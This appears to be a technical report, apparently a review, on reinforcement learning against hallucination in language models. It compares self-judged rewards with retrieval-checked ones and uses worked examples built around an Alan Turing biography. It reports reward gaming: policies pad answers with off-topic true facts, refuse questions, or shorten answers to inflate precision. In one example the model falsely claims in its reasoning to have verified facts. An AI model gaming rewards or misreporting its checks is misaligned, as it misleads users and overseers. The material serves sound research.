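# Self-judged versus retrieval-checked claims in reinforcement learning against hallucination

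## What the methods share and where they differ

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes an answer piece by piece, choosing each piece by probabilities that depend on the weights it learned in training. No step checks the text against the world. Researchers call it a hallucination when the model presents something false or invented as fact. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which misreport a document the user supplied, from extrinsic ones, which are factual errors from the model's own knowledge. Only the extrinsic kind matters here, because the user asks for a biography or an explanation without supplying documents, and the model has to answer from parametric knowledge, meaning whatever it can state or recognise from its weights alone.

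Researchers do not quite agree on what makes such an error a hallucination. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as content that conflicts with established facts. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) traces it to a mismatch between what a model writes and what it internally knows. When a model repeats a falsehood stored in its weights, that is a hallucination on the first view but arguably not on the second. Whether self-judging models strengthen their own errors is a question about exactly these cases, so from here on "hallucination" means a factual error, whatever the weights contain.

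A growing group of methods uses reinforcement learning to reduce hallucination. During training, a model produces an output, a scoring procedure assigns it a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this training well because a computer can check an answer exactly and with little computation. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a paper from Meta, that a long factual answer has no such checker, so some judge has to take its place.

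Judging a long answer as a whole discards most of the information in it, because a yes-or-no verdict gives the same zero to an answer with one mistake and an answer with almost nothing right. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) found an average of 4.4 separate facts per sentence in biographies that ChatGPT wrote, and 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not. It therefore breaks the text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and judges each one separately. Later papers often call them atomic claims, which doesn't imply that they are true.

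### One biography through the training loop

Take a prompt of the form that Min and colleagues used, "Tell me a bio of", followed by a name, here Alan Turing. The policy, which is the usual word for the language model under training, writes a fresh answer. Suppose it reads:

Alan Turing was an American mathematician, born in 1911. He worked at Bletchley Park during the Second World War and published "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" in 1950.

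The wrong nationality and birth year come from an example in Wen and colleagues. The newspaper is an invention for present purposes.

A language model now extracts the claims. It has to replace the pronouns as it goes, since "He worked at Bletchley Park" tells a judge nothing if the judge sees only that line. The result is six claims:

1. Alan Turing was a mathematician.
2. Alan Turing was American.
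3. Alan Turing was born in 1911.
4. Alan Turing worked at Bletchley Park during the Second World War.
5. Alan Turing published "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" in 1950.
6. Alan Turing read the newspaper every morning.

Some methods extract from a different place: *KnowRL* (2025) splits up the reasoning that the model writes before its answer.

Each claim then gets a score. A judge with access to Wikipedia would support claims 1, 4 and 5, reject 2 and 3 (Turing was British and born in 1912) and find no evidence for or against 6. A judge without documents can only estimate how likely each claim is to be true. It might return 0.99 for the claim that he was a mathematician, 0.4 for the one about his birth year and 0.5 for the one about the newspaper.

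The methods then turn the claim scores into a reward. The simplest rule uses the share of supported claims, which for the Turing biography is 3 out of 6, or 0.5. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a harsher rule that gives 1 to an answer without errors and 0 to any other, so the biography would score 0. RLFH, by Wen and colleagues, gives each claim a separate reward at the point in the text where the claim ends.

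The last step is the update. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same prompt. Suppose the policy wrote four biographies of Turing, with rewards of 0.5, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4. In the version that Chen and colleagues use, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, here 0.5, so the advantages are 0, +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. The algorithm makes the 0.8 answer more likely and the 0.3 and 0.4 answers less likely. It does not push the half-wrong biography above in either direction, because that biography's reward equals the average.

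Left alone, this loop can drift. A policy may stumble on odd text that scores well and reads terribly, or lose skills that the reward never touches. Most set-ups therefore charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy as it was at the start. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is to maximise the reward while staying close to the reference:

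average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every possible text and grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Wen and colleagues set β to 0.01 for a Qwen2.5 model and 0.05 for a Llama 3.1 model. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses the KL penalty to preserve the answers that the starting model already gets right. Because the penalty doesn't depend on whether a claim is true, it also protects confident errors, which are false claims that the model rates as probably true. Li and colleagues dropped the penalty when they trained a base model that had not been instruction-tuned, presumably because such a model is a poor reference to stay close to, and added a separate reward for general quality.

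The methods described so far train on-policy, meaning that each answer comes from the current version of the policy, so the judge scores the mistakes the model makes now. Offline training instead learns from a fixed set of answers collected once, usually with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of a better and a worse answer. For their offline comparison, Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt, rated the claims in all of them, and kept the pair with the widest gap in accuracy, provided that the two answers had similar lengths. Wen and colleagues object that the policy soon differs from the model that wrote the offline answers, and so learns from errors it may no longer make. Offline training can use a slow judge because the answers are scored before training starts. On-policy updates have to wait for the judge, which is much of the reason that scoring without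 a search engine is appealing.

### How precision favours a short answer

FActScore, the pipeline that Min and colleagues built for biographies, extracts the claims, checks them against Wikipedia and reports factual precision, the share of claims that are supported. It averages this share over only the prompts that the model answers, so refusals don't count. Min and colleagues chose to measure support by a named source instead of truth because sources can disagree.

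*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extended the idea to many kinds of questions. Its extractor keeps only claims that describe a single event or state, and skips advice, opinions and figures of speech. Each claim becomes a Google query, and the judge reads the titles and snippets of up to ten results.

Precision needs to be balanced by recall, the share of the facts worth telling that an answer contains. Nobody can list those facts for an open question, so Recall@K uses a target number K instead. It divides the number of supported claims by K and caps the result at 1. Song and colleagues set K, for each type of question, to the median number of claims that the tested models produced. Their main score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and Recall@K, 2 × precision × Recall@K / (precision + Recall@K). The name VeriScore therefore refers to both this combined score and the pipeline,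 from which many papers take only the precision.

With K set to 6, the Turing biography and two rivals come out as follows.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall@6 | F1@6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The biography above | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "Alan Turing was a mathematician." | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| A padded biography, half of it unsupported | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

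If precision is the whole reward, the single sentence scores highest, and the policy can learn to write it without learning more about Turing's life. Recall@6 has the opposite weakness because it gives full marks to a text with six unsupported claims.

Real models can also score higher by saying less. In every model that Min and colleagues tested, claims late in a biography were much less accurate than early ones, so stopping sooner raises the score. Refusing to answer helps too. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the biographies and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, only 0.5%. Min and colleagues suspect that these refusals raised ChatGPT's score, which was 58.3% against InstructGPT's 42.5%. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, compared several rewards and found that strict ones for supported claims improve support but reduce coverage of the question. Answers don't always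 shrink, however. When Chen and colleagues trained on precision alone, supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 in the original model to 30.0, although some of the added facts had little to do with the question.

Chen and colleagues also distrust Recall@K. They call K semi-arbitrary and prefer to report the number of supported claims. They further object that the measure can exceed 1, but the formula of Song and colleagues caps it at 1. The objection to K still holds, because a single target for a whole dataset requires as many facts about an obscure village priest as about Turing.

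### Who judges, and what the judge reads

Wen and colleagues call RLFH a self-alignment method, and the policy judges its own claims, but it uses Wikipedia passages to do so. Li and colleagues describe the rewards in their method, KLCF, as "derived entirely from the base model's internal knowledge". KLCF's scorer reads no reference text while the policy trains, but it was itself trained on claims that a larger model had checked against Wikipedia. Which model judges a claim and where the evidence comes from are largely separate design choices, and the terms "self" and "internal" blur them together.

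The methods differ in their judge and in the evidence it uses. The judge can be the policy itself, a sibling model (one with the same origin, such as a frozen copy or a fine-tuned version of the same base model) or an unrelated model. It can work without evidence, with passages that a search retrieves during training, or with verdicts reached before training from retrieved passages.

| Judge | No evidence | Passages retrieved during training | Verdicts from passages retrieved before training |
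|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | Intuitor | RLFH | – |
| A sibling model | P(True) from a frozen copy | RLFH with a frozen copy as judge | KLCF |
| An unrelated model | – | RLFH on Qwen2.5-7B, with Llama-3.1-8B as judge | – |

Intuitor, which Li and colleagues use as a baseline, rewards the policy for confidence in its own output and rates the whole answer rather than individual claims. P(True) is the probability that a model gives to "True" when a prompt asks whether a stated claim is true. A designer can ask the current policy this question as easily as a frozen copy, so P(True) also fits the top row. The middle column lists one method three times because Wen and colleagues kept their procedure and changed the judge. A dash means only that this report has no example for that cell.

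Some systems fall between these categories because the judge is related to the policy. Chen and colleagues use Llama-3.1-8B as the policy and Llama-3.3-70B, which reads Google results, as the judge. The two models share no weights, but they have the same maker and probably much of the same training text. Similarly, the Wikipedia verdicts behind KLCF came from Qwen2.5-72B, which judged claims from smaller Qwen2.5 models. A larger model from the same family is a less independent judge than a model from another company, though this probably matters less when the judge has retrieved passages to read.

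Chen and colleagues reject judging without evidence outright for long answers, because even the best models hallucinate when they assess facts. Li and colleagues, however, cite earlier work that obtained useful rewards from internal knowledge alone. Which view is right depends on how many of a model's errors are confident ones, since a judge with the same knowledge as the policy can catch low-confidence errors but not confident ones.

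### Claims that the evidence does not settle

Sources contradict the claim that Turing was born in 1911, but the claim about his newspaper is unverifiable, meaning that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts it. It may be invented, it may be true but obscure, or the search may have missed the right page.

Claims that a search cannot settle are far more common than claims it refutes. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against Google results. The results supported 176 claims (55%), contradicted 9 (2.8%) and left 135 (about 42%) undecided. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore merges them with the undecided claims into one "unsupported" class. A low VeriScore precision score therefore mostly reflects undecided claims, and reading it as a rate of falsehoods overstates how many claims the search contradicted.

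A claim's absence from the sources can still be evidence against it. Min and colleagues describe a generated biography that credits the actress Julia Faye with the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentions the other, and one would expect a film credit to appear there. They also describe a claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which the annotators marked as unsupported because his own page omits it, although the newspaper's page confirms it.

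The training methods differ in how they treat undecided claims. If the reward treats them as false, the policy has as much reason to drop an obscure truth as an invented claim. RLFH labels them "Vague" and, for its Qwen2.5 policy, deducts 1.0 for a vague claim and 1.7 for a wrong one. Li and colleagues leave undecided claims out when they train their scorer, which removes many claims. In the 14-billion-parameter model's responses to one set of Wikipedia-based prompts, 33,760 claims were undecided and 9,415 were refuted. A judge without evidence has no label for undecided claims. It gives the newspaper claim a middling probability, perhaps the same one it gives a false birth year that it half doubts, and it gives a high probability to any false claim it has firmly learned.

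## Checking claims against web or Wikipedia text during training

A judge given a web page about Alan Turing can catch a false birth year even if the policy rates that year as almost certainly right. This is the main argument for retrieval, but the accuracy of the reward then depends on the passages the search returns and how well the judge reads them. Teams at Meta, at the University of Washington with the Allen Institute for AI, and at Peking University with the electronics company Xiaomi have each built retrieval checks into reinforcement learning. They treat claims without evidence quite differently, which affects what their trained models write.

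### Meta's search-graded reward

Chen and colleagues wanted a model that reasons before it answers without inventing more facts as a result. Existing reasoning models do badly at this. Across six benchmarks of long answers, DeepSeek-R1 had a factual precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't use long reasoning. The team started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that scored 45.0%.

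They had Llama 4 write 7,000 training questions in the style of real chat logs and fact-seeking prompts, for example how saltwater barriers protect coastal aquifers. They spent 3,000 of these on a warm-up, in which the model wrote ten answers to each question, VeriScore picked the most precise one, and the model learned to imitate it. The remaining 4,000 went to reinforcement learning, with four fresh answers per question. The policy writes its reasoning and its answer in separately marked blocks, and an output that breaks this format earns −1. VeriScore's extraction, Google search and verdicts then run on the answer block alone, with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as both extractor and judge. Running these steps in parallel cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds, which makes the check fast enough for on-policy training. The output is two counts: T, the number of claims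 in the answer, and F, the number that the search results support. They enter this formula:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

F / (T + 1) is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The term log(1 + F) rewards detail, with each further supported claim adding less than the one before. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Here the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both writes the reference answer and acts as the judge. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and preference count relative to precision.

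The half-wrong Turing biography has six claims, three of them supported, so its precision term is 3/7, or 0.43. With λ = 0.01 and a natural logarithm, the detail term is 0.01 × log 4, or 0.01. If the judge prefers the biography to the reference answer and μ = 0.1, it gains another 0.10, for a total of 0.54. Comparing this score with those of two invented responses shows what the formula rewards.

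| Answer | F | T | Precision term | Detail term | Preference term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The half-wrong biography, preferred to the reference | 3 | 6 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| "Alan Turing was a mathematician." | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.51 |
| The same sentence plus 19 true facts about the history of computing | 20 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.98 |

With the extra terms, the biography scores higher than the one-line answer. The padded answer still scores far higher than both, even though it contains almost no information about Turing.

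Chen and colleagues saw a padded answer in their early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes is, the model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Nearly every claim was true, so precision and detail were both high. Neither reflects whether the answer is relevant to the question, so the formula also needs the preference term. The detail term is meant to stop the policy from giving only a few safe facts.

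In the experiments, only the preference term proved necessary. Training on precision alone did not shorten the answers, but a GPT-4o judge preferred them to the starting model's answers only 43.5% of the time. Adding the detail term at λ = 0.01 raised precision to 74.5%, the best of any version, and supported claims to 38.3 per answer, but lowered this win rate to 36.9%. The model had learned to include general true statements that had little to do with the question. Precision plus the preference term gave 68.1% precision and a 54.4% win rate. The paper's main results use this version, which leaves out the detail term (λ = 0).

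Adding 1 to the denominator may explain why precision alone didn't shorten the answers. One correct claim scores only 1/2 under this formula and ten correct claims score 10/11, so the precision term slightly rewards length.

With μ at 0.1, winning the comparison counts as much as about ten points of precision, which would not have been enough to change the outcome on the Wildes question. The preference term still moved the average win rate by eleven points, presumably because the four answers to a question usually differ in precision by less than ten points, so winning the comparison determines which one the update favours.

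### What Meta's model gained

In the paper's summary figures, the hallucination rate falls by 23.1 percentage points and the number of supported claims per answer rises by 23%. The hallucination rate here is the share of claims that VeriScore marks as unsupported. The results for the six benchmarks are below, with the starting model's value before the arrow.

| Benchmark | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the starting model (%) |
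|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0 → 79.4 | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2 |
| FAVA | 48.3 → 70.3 | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3 |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2 → 79.7 | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4 |
| Biography | 25.9 → 47.1 | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8 |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2 → 54.8 | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1 |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3 → 77.1 | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8 |

Precision rose by 19 to 33 points on every benchmark, but the gain in detail was uneven. The number of supported claims barely moved on LongFact and FAVA, and rose by far the most on Factory-Hard, a set of prompts that people selected and checked because leading models fail on them. Factory-Hard is also the only benchmark where the trained model lost more comparisons than it won. More true statements on hard questions, in answers that the judge likes less, looks like a mild case of the Wildes problem, though the paper doesn't examine it. The reported 23% rise in supported claims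 should be about 20%, because the six starting values average 24.1, not the 23.5 that the paper prints.

Nearly half of the precision gain came from the warm-up, before any reinforcement learning. The warm-up raised average precision from 45.0% to 55.9%, while supported claims fell to 17.5 per answer. Reinforcement learning then added another 12 points of precision and restored the detail. Offline training with DPO from the same warm-up reached practically the same precision, 67.8%, but its answers won only 37.8% of comparisons. The difference between offline and on-policy training does not fully explain that gap, since the team chose the DPO pairs by precision without any preference term. On-policy training without that term also won less than 50% of comparisons.

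The checking happens only during training, where it changes how the model writes. The trained model has no search engine when it answers a user. In one of the paper's examples, about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the starting model's answer lists the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist on the staff and gives an exact number of emergency visits that Chen and colleagues mark as invented. The trained model's answer leaves such details out. However, its reasoning includes the hospital's street address and the remark that the information should be correct, "as I've verified it before", although the model had no way to verify it.

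Chen and colleagues tried to make their final tests more independent by using the original VeriScore, with a different extractor and judge from those used in training. The checking procedure and search engine were still the same. They did not have people check the answers because they found it too expensive, at an estimated $4 per answer. They acknowledge that a model trained against one checking pipeline may learn that pipeline's quirks.

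### A reward for contradicting nothing

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, drops claim extraction from the reward. The team took questions from WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and OpenAI models, and kept those whose replies contained checkable facts. Before training, they searched Google with each question's reference reply, saved up to ten web pages per question, and discarded questions with fewer than three. During training, the keyword-matching algorithm BM25 picks the eight passages from those pages that best match the policy's answer. Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family as the policy, then reads the passages and the whole answer in a single pass.

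The verdict is 1 if nothing in the answer contradicts the passages and 0 otherwise, so an answer can include information that the passages never mention and still get a 1. Suppose the Turing biography had his nationality and birth year right but kept the invented newspaper habit. VeriScore would count five of its six claims as supported, while this reward would be 1. The paper calls this a binary retrieval-augmented reward, or binary RAR.

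An answer of "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it also earns 1. The usual scheme for short questions gives it 0, the same as a wrong answer, so a policy loses nothing by guessing, whereas under the binary reward guessing can only lower the score. Nothing in the reward itself stops a policy from refusing every question, so the KL penalty has to do that. Refusing adds no reward and increases the penalty when the model already gives a right answer, but it raises the reward from 0 to 1 when the model would get the answer wrong. The easiest way to score well is therefore to keep the right answers and give up the wrong ones, provided the penalty is strong enough. In one ablation with β = 0.001, the policy collapsed into short, uninformative answers, and β = 0.003 prevented this. The paper lists 0.001 as the setting for its main 8-billion-parameter model, so the safe value seems to depend on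 the model.

The team trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, and also trained them with VeriScore as the reward. The table gives hallucination rates for Qwen3-8B. For the long-answer tests, Biography and WildHallucination, the rate is the share of unsupported claims; GPT-4.1 extracted the claims and GPT-4.1-mini judged them. For PopQA, which asks short questions about well-known and obscure subjects, and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, it is the share of questions the model got wrong when the prompt allowed it to say "I don't know".

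| Qwen3-8B | Biography | WildHallucination | PopQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.2 | 47.6 | 71.2 | 50.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 51.7 | 29.5 | 43.6 | 41.1 |
| Binary reward | 45.8 | 29.2 | 26.8 | 28.3 |

On long answers, the average fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. The abstract reports this as a 39.3% reduction, which is relative, but its reductions for PopQA (44.4) and GPQA (21.7) are in percentage points. Qwen3-4B showed a similar drop, from 66.2% to 37.7%. Almost all of the advantage over VeriScore on long answers came from the biographies, since the two rewards are level on WildHallucination.

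Training removed most of the incorrect claims from the models' biographies and almost none of the correct ones. An average biography went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims went from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, the paper's percentages work out to about 20 right answers, 71 wrong answers and 9 abstentions per 100 questions before training, and 18 right, 27 wrong and 55 abstentions after. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after. The model had learned no new facts, and the whole improvement came from withholding answers that would mostly have been wrong.

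That result probably depends on the wording of the prompt. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* tested something close to this by including an instruction to say "I don't know" in only half of its training prompts. When the test prompts left the instruction out, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The PopQA and GPQA tests both include the instruction, so they don't show that the same model would abstain as often in ordinary conversation.

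The binary reward also did less damage to general chat quality. On AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4.1 judge compares chat answers, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with the binary reward and to 42.2 with VeriScore. But the VeriScore reward, as the paper describes it, has no preference term, and Chen and colleagues had already found that rewarding precision without one lowers quality. The drop to 42.2 is therefore evidence against using precision as the only reward, but it doesn't test Meta's full formula. Later work such as *Only Say What You Know* uses both the binary and VeriScore rewards as baselines.

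### Requiring support for every claim

The Peking University and Xiaomi team took the opposite approach to claims without evidence. In their December 2025 paper, which includes the "I don't know" test, they instruct the judge to be extremely strict and to mark a sentence as unsupported unless it finds a clear passage that backs it. The factual part of the reward is 1 only if every claim in the answer has support.

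Such a harsh rule needs evidence that covers the question, and the team built its training set in a useful way to get it. They started from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with stored search results, and kept the questions that their model answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts, so that the knowledge was present but unreliable. A language model then read the stored pages and rewrote each question as an open one that those pages could answer. For example, "Who won the 2008 Wimbledon men's final?" might become a request to introduce Rafael Nadal and explain his nickname. Only the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, sees the pages during training. The reward also includes a small penalty for thin answers and another for garbled text.

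Training raised precision a lot and shortened answers, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to search. For Qwen3-4B on FActScore biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 28.7% to 75.7% while the number of claims halved, from 16.6 to 8.0. Multiplying these figures gives about 4.8 correct claims per biography before training and 6.1 after. On LongFact, the same calculation gives about 20 correct claims before and 14 after, a loss of roughly three in ten, while accuracy rose seven points from 89.9%. When the team checked the biographies by hand, they found that the trained model had refused about 30% of them.

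These numbers come from a version in which the policy also writes a short summary of its reasoning for the judge to score. Scoring the full reasoning lowered performance on LongFact. The team suspects that the judge treated tentative steps as final claims, even though the policy corrected them a few lines later.

In August 2026 the same group, Wang and colleagues, tried to fix the thin answers directly by giving every training question a checklist of points that a good answer should cover. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash drafted the checklists, and GPT-OSS-120B merged them. With support as the only reward, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers free of unsupported sentences rose from 21.4% to 41.2%, but checklist coverage fell from 45.9% to 33.4%. With an adapted version of Meta's formula, 30.8% of answers had no unsupported sentences and coverage was 41.8%. Rewarding support, coverage and preference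 together gave 27.3% support and 49.9% coverage, both higher than before training.

These results are limited evidence about facts recalled from the weights, for two reasons. Half of the 4,000 training prompts came with no documents, and on those the judge, an unrelated model, relied on its own knowledge. Two of the four tests behind the averages also give the model a document to work from. On the closed-book biographies, where it has only its weights, Qwen3-4B wrote a fully supported answer about 10% of the time before training and under 1% after training with any of the rewards. Wang and colleagues attribute the near-zero scores to what the model knows about the people, which this kind of training doesn't change.

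### How the check goes wrong

A retrieval-backed verifier can fail before it searches, when it extracts claims from the answer. *VeriFact* (2025) addresses extractors that produce incomplete facts or lose the relation between two facts. Suppose an answer states that Turing worked on the Enigma cipher before the Polish mathematicians did, when in fact they worked on it first. If the extractor returns "Turing worked on Enigma" and "Polish mathematicians worked on Enigma", both claims are true, so checking them against retrieved text will not reveal the error.

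The search may also miss a relevant page or use a source that doesn't contain the information. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) measured how much this matters for biographies. Three annotators with access to the whole internet judged 786 facts, and the paper treated their majority verdict as the truth. FActScore agreed with that verdict on only 70.0% of the facts, mainly because Wikipedia didn't cover enough. SAFE, an earlier pipeline that searches the web, agreed on 84.5%, and the paper's own web-based method agreed on 89.3%. Agreement among the annotators was substantial but not perfect.

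The choice of search tool can greatly change the verdicts even when the documents and the judge stay the same. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, checked claims from long medical answers against 30.3 million medical passages, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. When they replaced a popular retriever with a stronger one, the share of claims for which GPT-5.4 found no evidence fell from 26% to 8%, and the share it judged supported rose from 65% to 78%. A policy trained against the weaker retriever would have lost credit for many claims whose evidence was in the collection.

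The effect of a missed page depends on the reward. If an answer makes six true claims and the search finds supporting pages for only five, Meta's precision term drops from 6/7 to 5/7 (0.86 to 0.71), and the strict reward from Peking University and Xiaomi drops from 1 to 0. The binary reward stays at 1 because it drops only when a page contradicts a claim. It therefore also gives full marks to a made-up claim that no page contradicts. Its saved pages make this more likely, since they were found by searching for evidence about a different answer.

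Sometimes the search returns a passage on the right topic that doesn't fit the claim. Huang and colleagues give the example of a judge checking the claim that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours against a passage that states the dose per kilogram of body weight. They left Wikipedia out of their collection because it kept returning lines from medical TV dramas.

The judge can get the verdict wrong even with good passages. Huang and colleagues sorted the errors in the judges' written reasoning and found that judges relied on the wrong passage, misunderstood the right one, overstated the strength of the evidence, brought in facts that no passage contained, or reached a verdict at odds with their own reasoning. To see how many real errors get through, they compared the pipeline with clinicians who had marked false statements in answers about mental health and pregnancy. On the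 most carefully checked subset, the best retriever with GPT-5.4 refuted only 25.6% of the claims that the clinicians marked as errors. Counting "no evidence" and "ambiguous" verdicts as detections raised this to 55.8%, but then more than half of the claims it flagged were false alarms. Bigger or medically trained judges also missed most of the errors. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model caught 34.9%, and MedGemma, which Google fine-tuned for medicine, caught 16.3%. The same pipeline did much better on ready-made scientific claims written to be checkable. Medicine is a hard case, so these figures shouldn't be read as typical of biographies.

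*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent measurements for general topics. It reports the false support rate, the share of unsupported claims that a verifier passes as supported. This is the most harmful error for training because it rewards the policy for making unsupported claims. The table shows the results on FaStFact-Bench, a test set with human labels.

| Verifier | Search | False support rate (%) |
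|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | no | 89.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 61.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | no | 42.1 |
| SAFE | yes | 65.6 |
| VeriScore | yes | 50.3 |
| FActScore | yes | 47.4 |
| VeriFastScore, a faster successor to VeriScore | yes | 36.3 |
| EAVer on Qwen3-8B | yes | 35.9 |

Even the best of these passes more than a third of the unsupported claims. Using a search engine also doesn't guarantee better judgments. Claude Opus 4.8, working from memory, passed fewer unsupported claims than VeriScore did with Google, but on the study's other test set Opus 4.8 passed 68.8% and VeriScore 55.5%. The difference is larger for a small model, Qwen3-8B, which passed 89.7% without search and 35.9% after Zheng and colleagues trained it to search and to weigh what it found.

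SAFE's 65.6% false support rate and its 84.5% agreement with people on the biography facts come from different test sets, but a judge can have high values on both measures even on the same set. If 80 of 100 claims are supported, a judge that accepts all 80 and 13 of the 20 unsupported ones agrees with people on 87 claims but has a false support rate of 65%. Overall agreement is therefore a poor measure of a judge's ability to catch errors when errors are the minority.

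These rates don't transfer from one set of answers to another. VeriScore gave the untrained Llama model a precision of only 25.9% on biographies. If it had accepted half of all unsupported claims there, it could only have given so low a figure by also rejecting more than half of the supported ones. More likely the false support rate was lower on those answers, perhaps because the web has nothing on invented details about obscure people that a judge could mistake for support. The 50% figure shows how far off VeriScore can be, but it can't be used to correct Meta's results.

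The human labels also contain errors. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), GPT-4-class models with checking tools matched the reference verdicts on long factual answers better than human annotators did. The choice of judge can matter as much as the reward. Wang and colleagues had two judges grade the same closed-book biographies from a DeepSeek-distilled model trained with the adapted Meta reward. Gemini 3 Flash rated 15.6% of them fully supported, while GPT-OSS-120B rated 41.4% fully supported.

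A judge's random mistakes mostly slow learning down, because they cancel out over thousands of answers. But a judge that is consistently lenient towards one kind of answer teaches the policy to produce that kind. The binary reward team saw this when they replaced the 0-or-1 verdict with a rating from 0 to 10 by the same judge reading the same passages. The judge gave higher ratings to certain styles of writing, and the policy learned to write that way.

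## Scoring claims from the model's own knowledge

A judge without documents avoids errors from searches that miss a relevant page, and each score takes one short model call instead of a Google query and a prompt full of snippets. The case for trusting the score is that a model may identify correct facts that it fails to generate. For example, a policy that writes "born in 1911" might still rate the correct year, 1912, as more likely when a prompt offers both, and training could use that rating to correct its output.

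### Asking whether a claim is true

P(True) is the most direct signal. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, showed a model a question and a proposed answer, followed by two options, (A) True and (B) False. The model's probabilities for the two letters give the score:

P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

P(True) is p(A) divided by p(A) + p(B), which excludes the small probability the model assigns to any other text. If p(A) is 0.72 and p(B) is 0.18, P(True) is 0.72/0.90 = 0.8.

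Kadavath and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters, most of them without chat training. When given answer options, the largest model assigned probabilities that matched how often it was right, apart from some overconfidence at the extremes. Judging its own answers was harder. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability it gave that its answer was correct, was near 50% for typical answers. Adding examples fixed much of the calibration but did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. Models of every size were also better at sorting a smaller model's answers than their own, probably because a model already finds its own wrong answers plausible. The same difficulty applies in training, where the policy's own claims need judging.

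Answers with a P(True) above 0.5, where P(True) is the probability the model assigns to its own answer being correct, were far more often correct than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. Chat training made the probabilities less accurate, but a single adjustment that spread them out more evenly largely corrected this. The tests covered trivia, arithmetic, story completion and code, so they give no direct evidence about claims taken from long biographies.

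A score can be good in two ways. It is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the claims that score 0.8 are true. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the scores and the actual frequencies. A score discriminates if true claims score higher than false ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that a random true claim outscores a random false one, where 0.5 is chance. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model can have perfect calibration and no discrimination. If 60% of claims are true and the judge gives every claim 0.6, the ECE is zero. This judge is useless as a reward because every answer gets 0.6, so every advantage in the group is zero and the policy learns nothing.

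A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated but poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, or the reverse. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports both properties for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Meta started from. With a plain few-shot prompt, the model had a low ECE of 0.046 on TriviaQA, but its AUROC was 0.532, barely above chance. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it had a poor ECE of 0.386 but a decent AUROC of 0.794. The paper's own claim-level method had an AUROC of 0.549 on TriviaQA and 0.181 on TruthfulQA, where wrong answers mostly scored higher than right ones.

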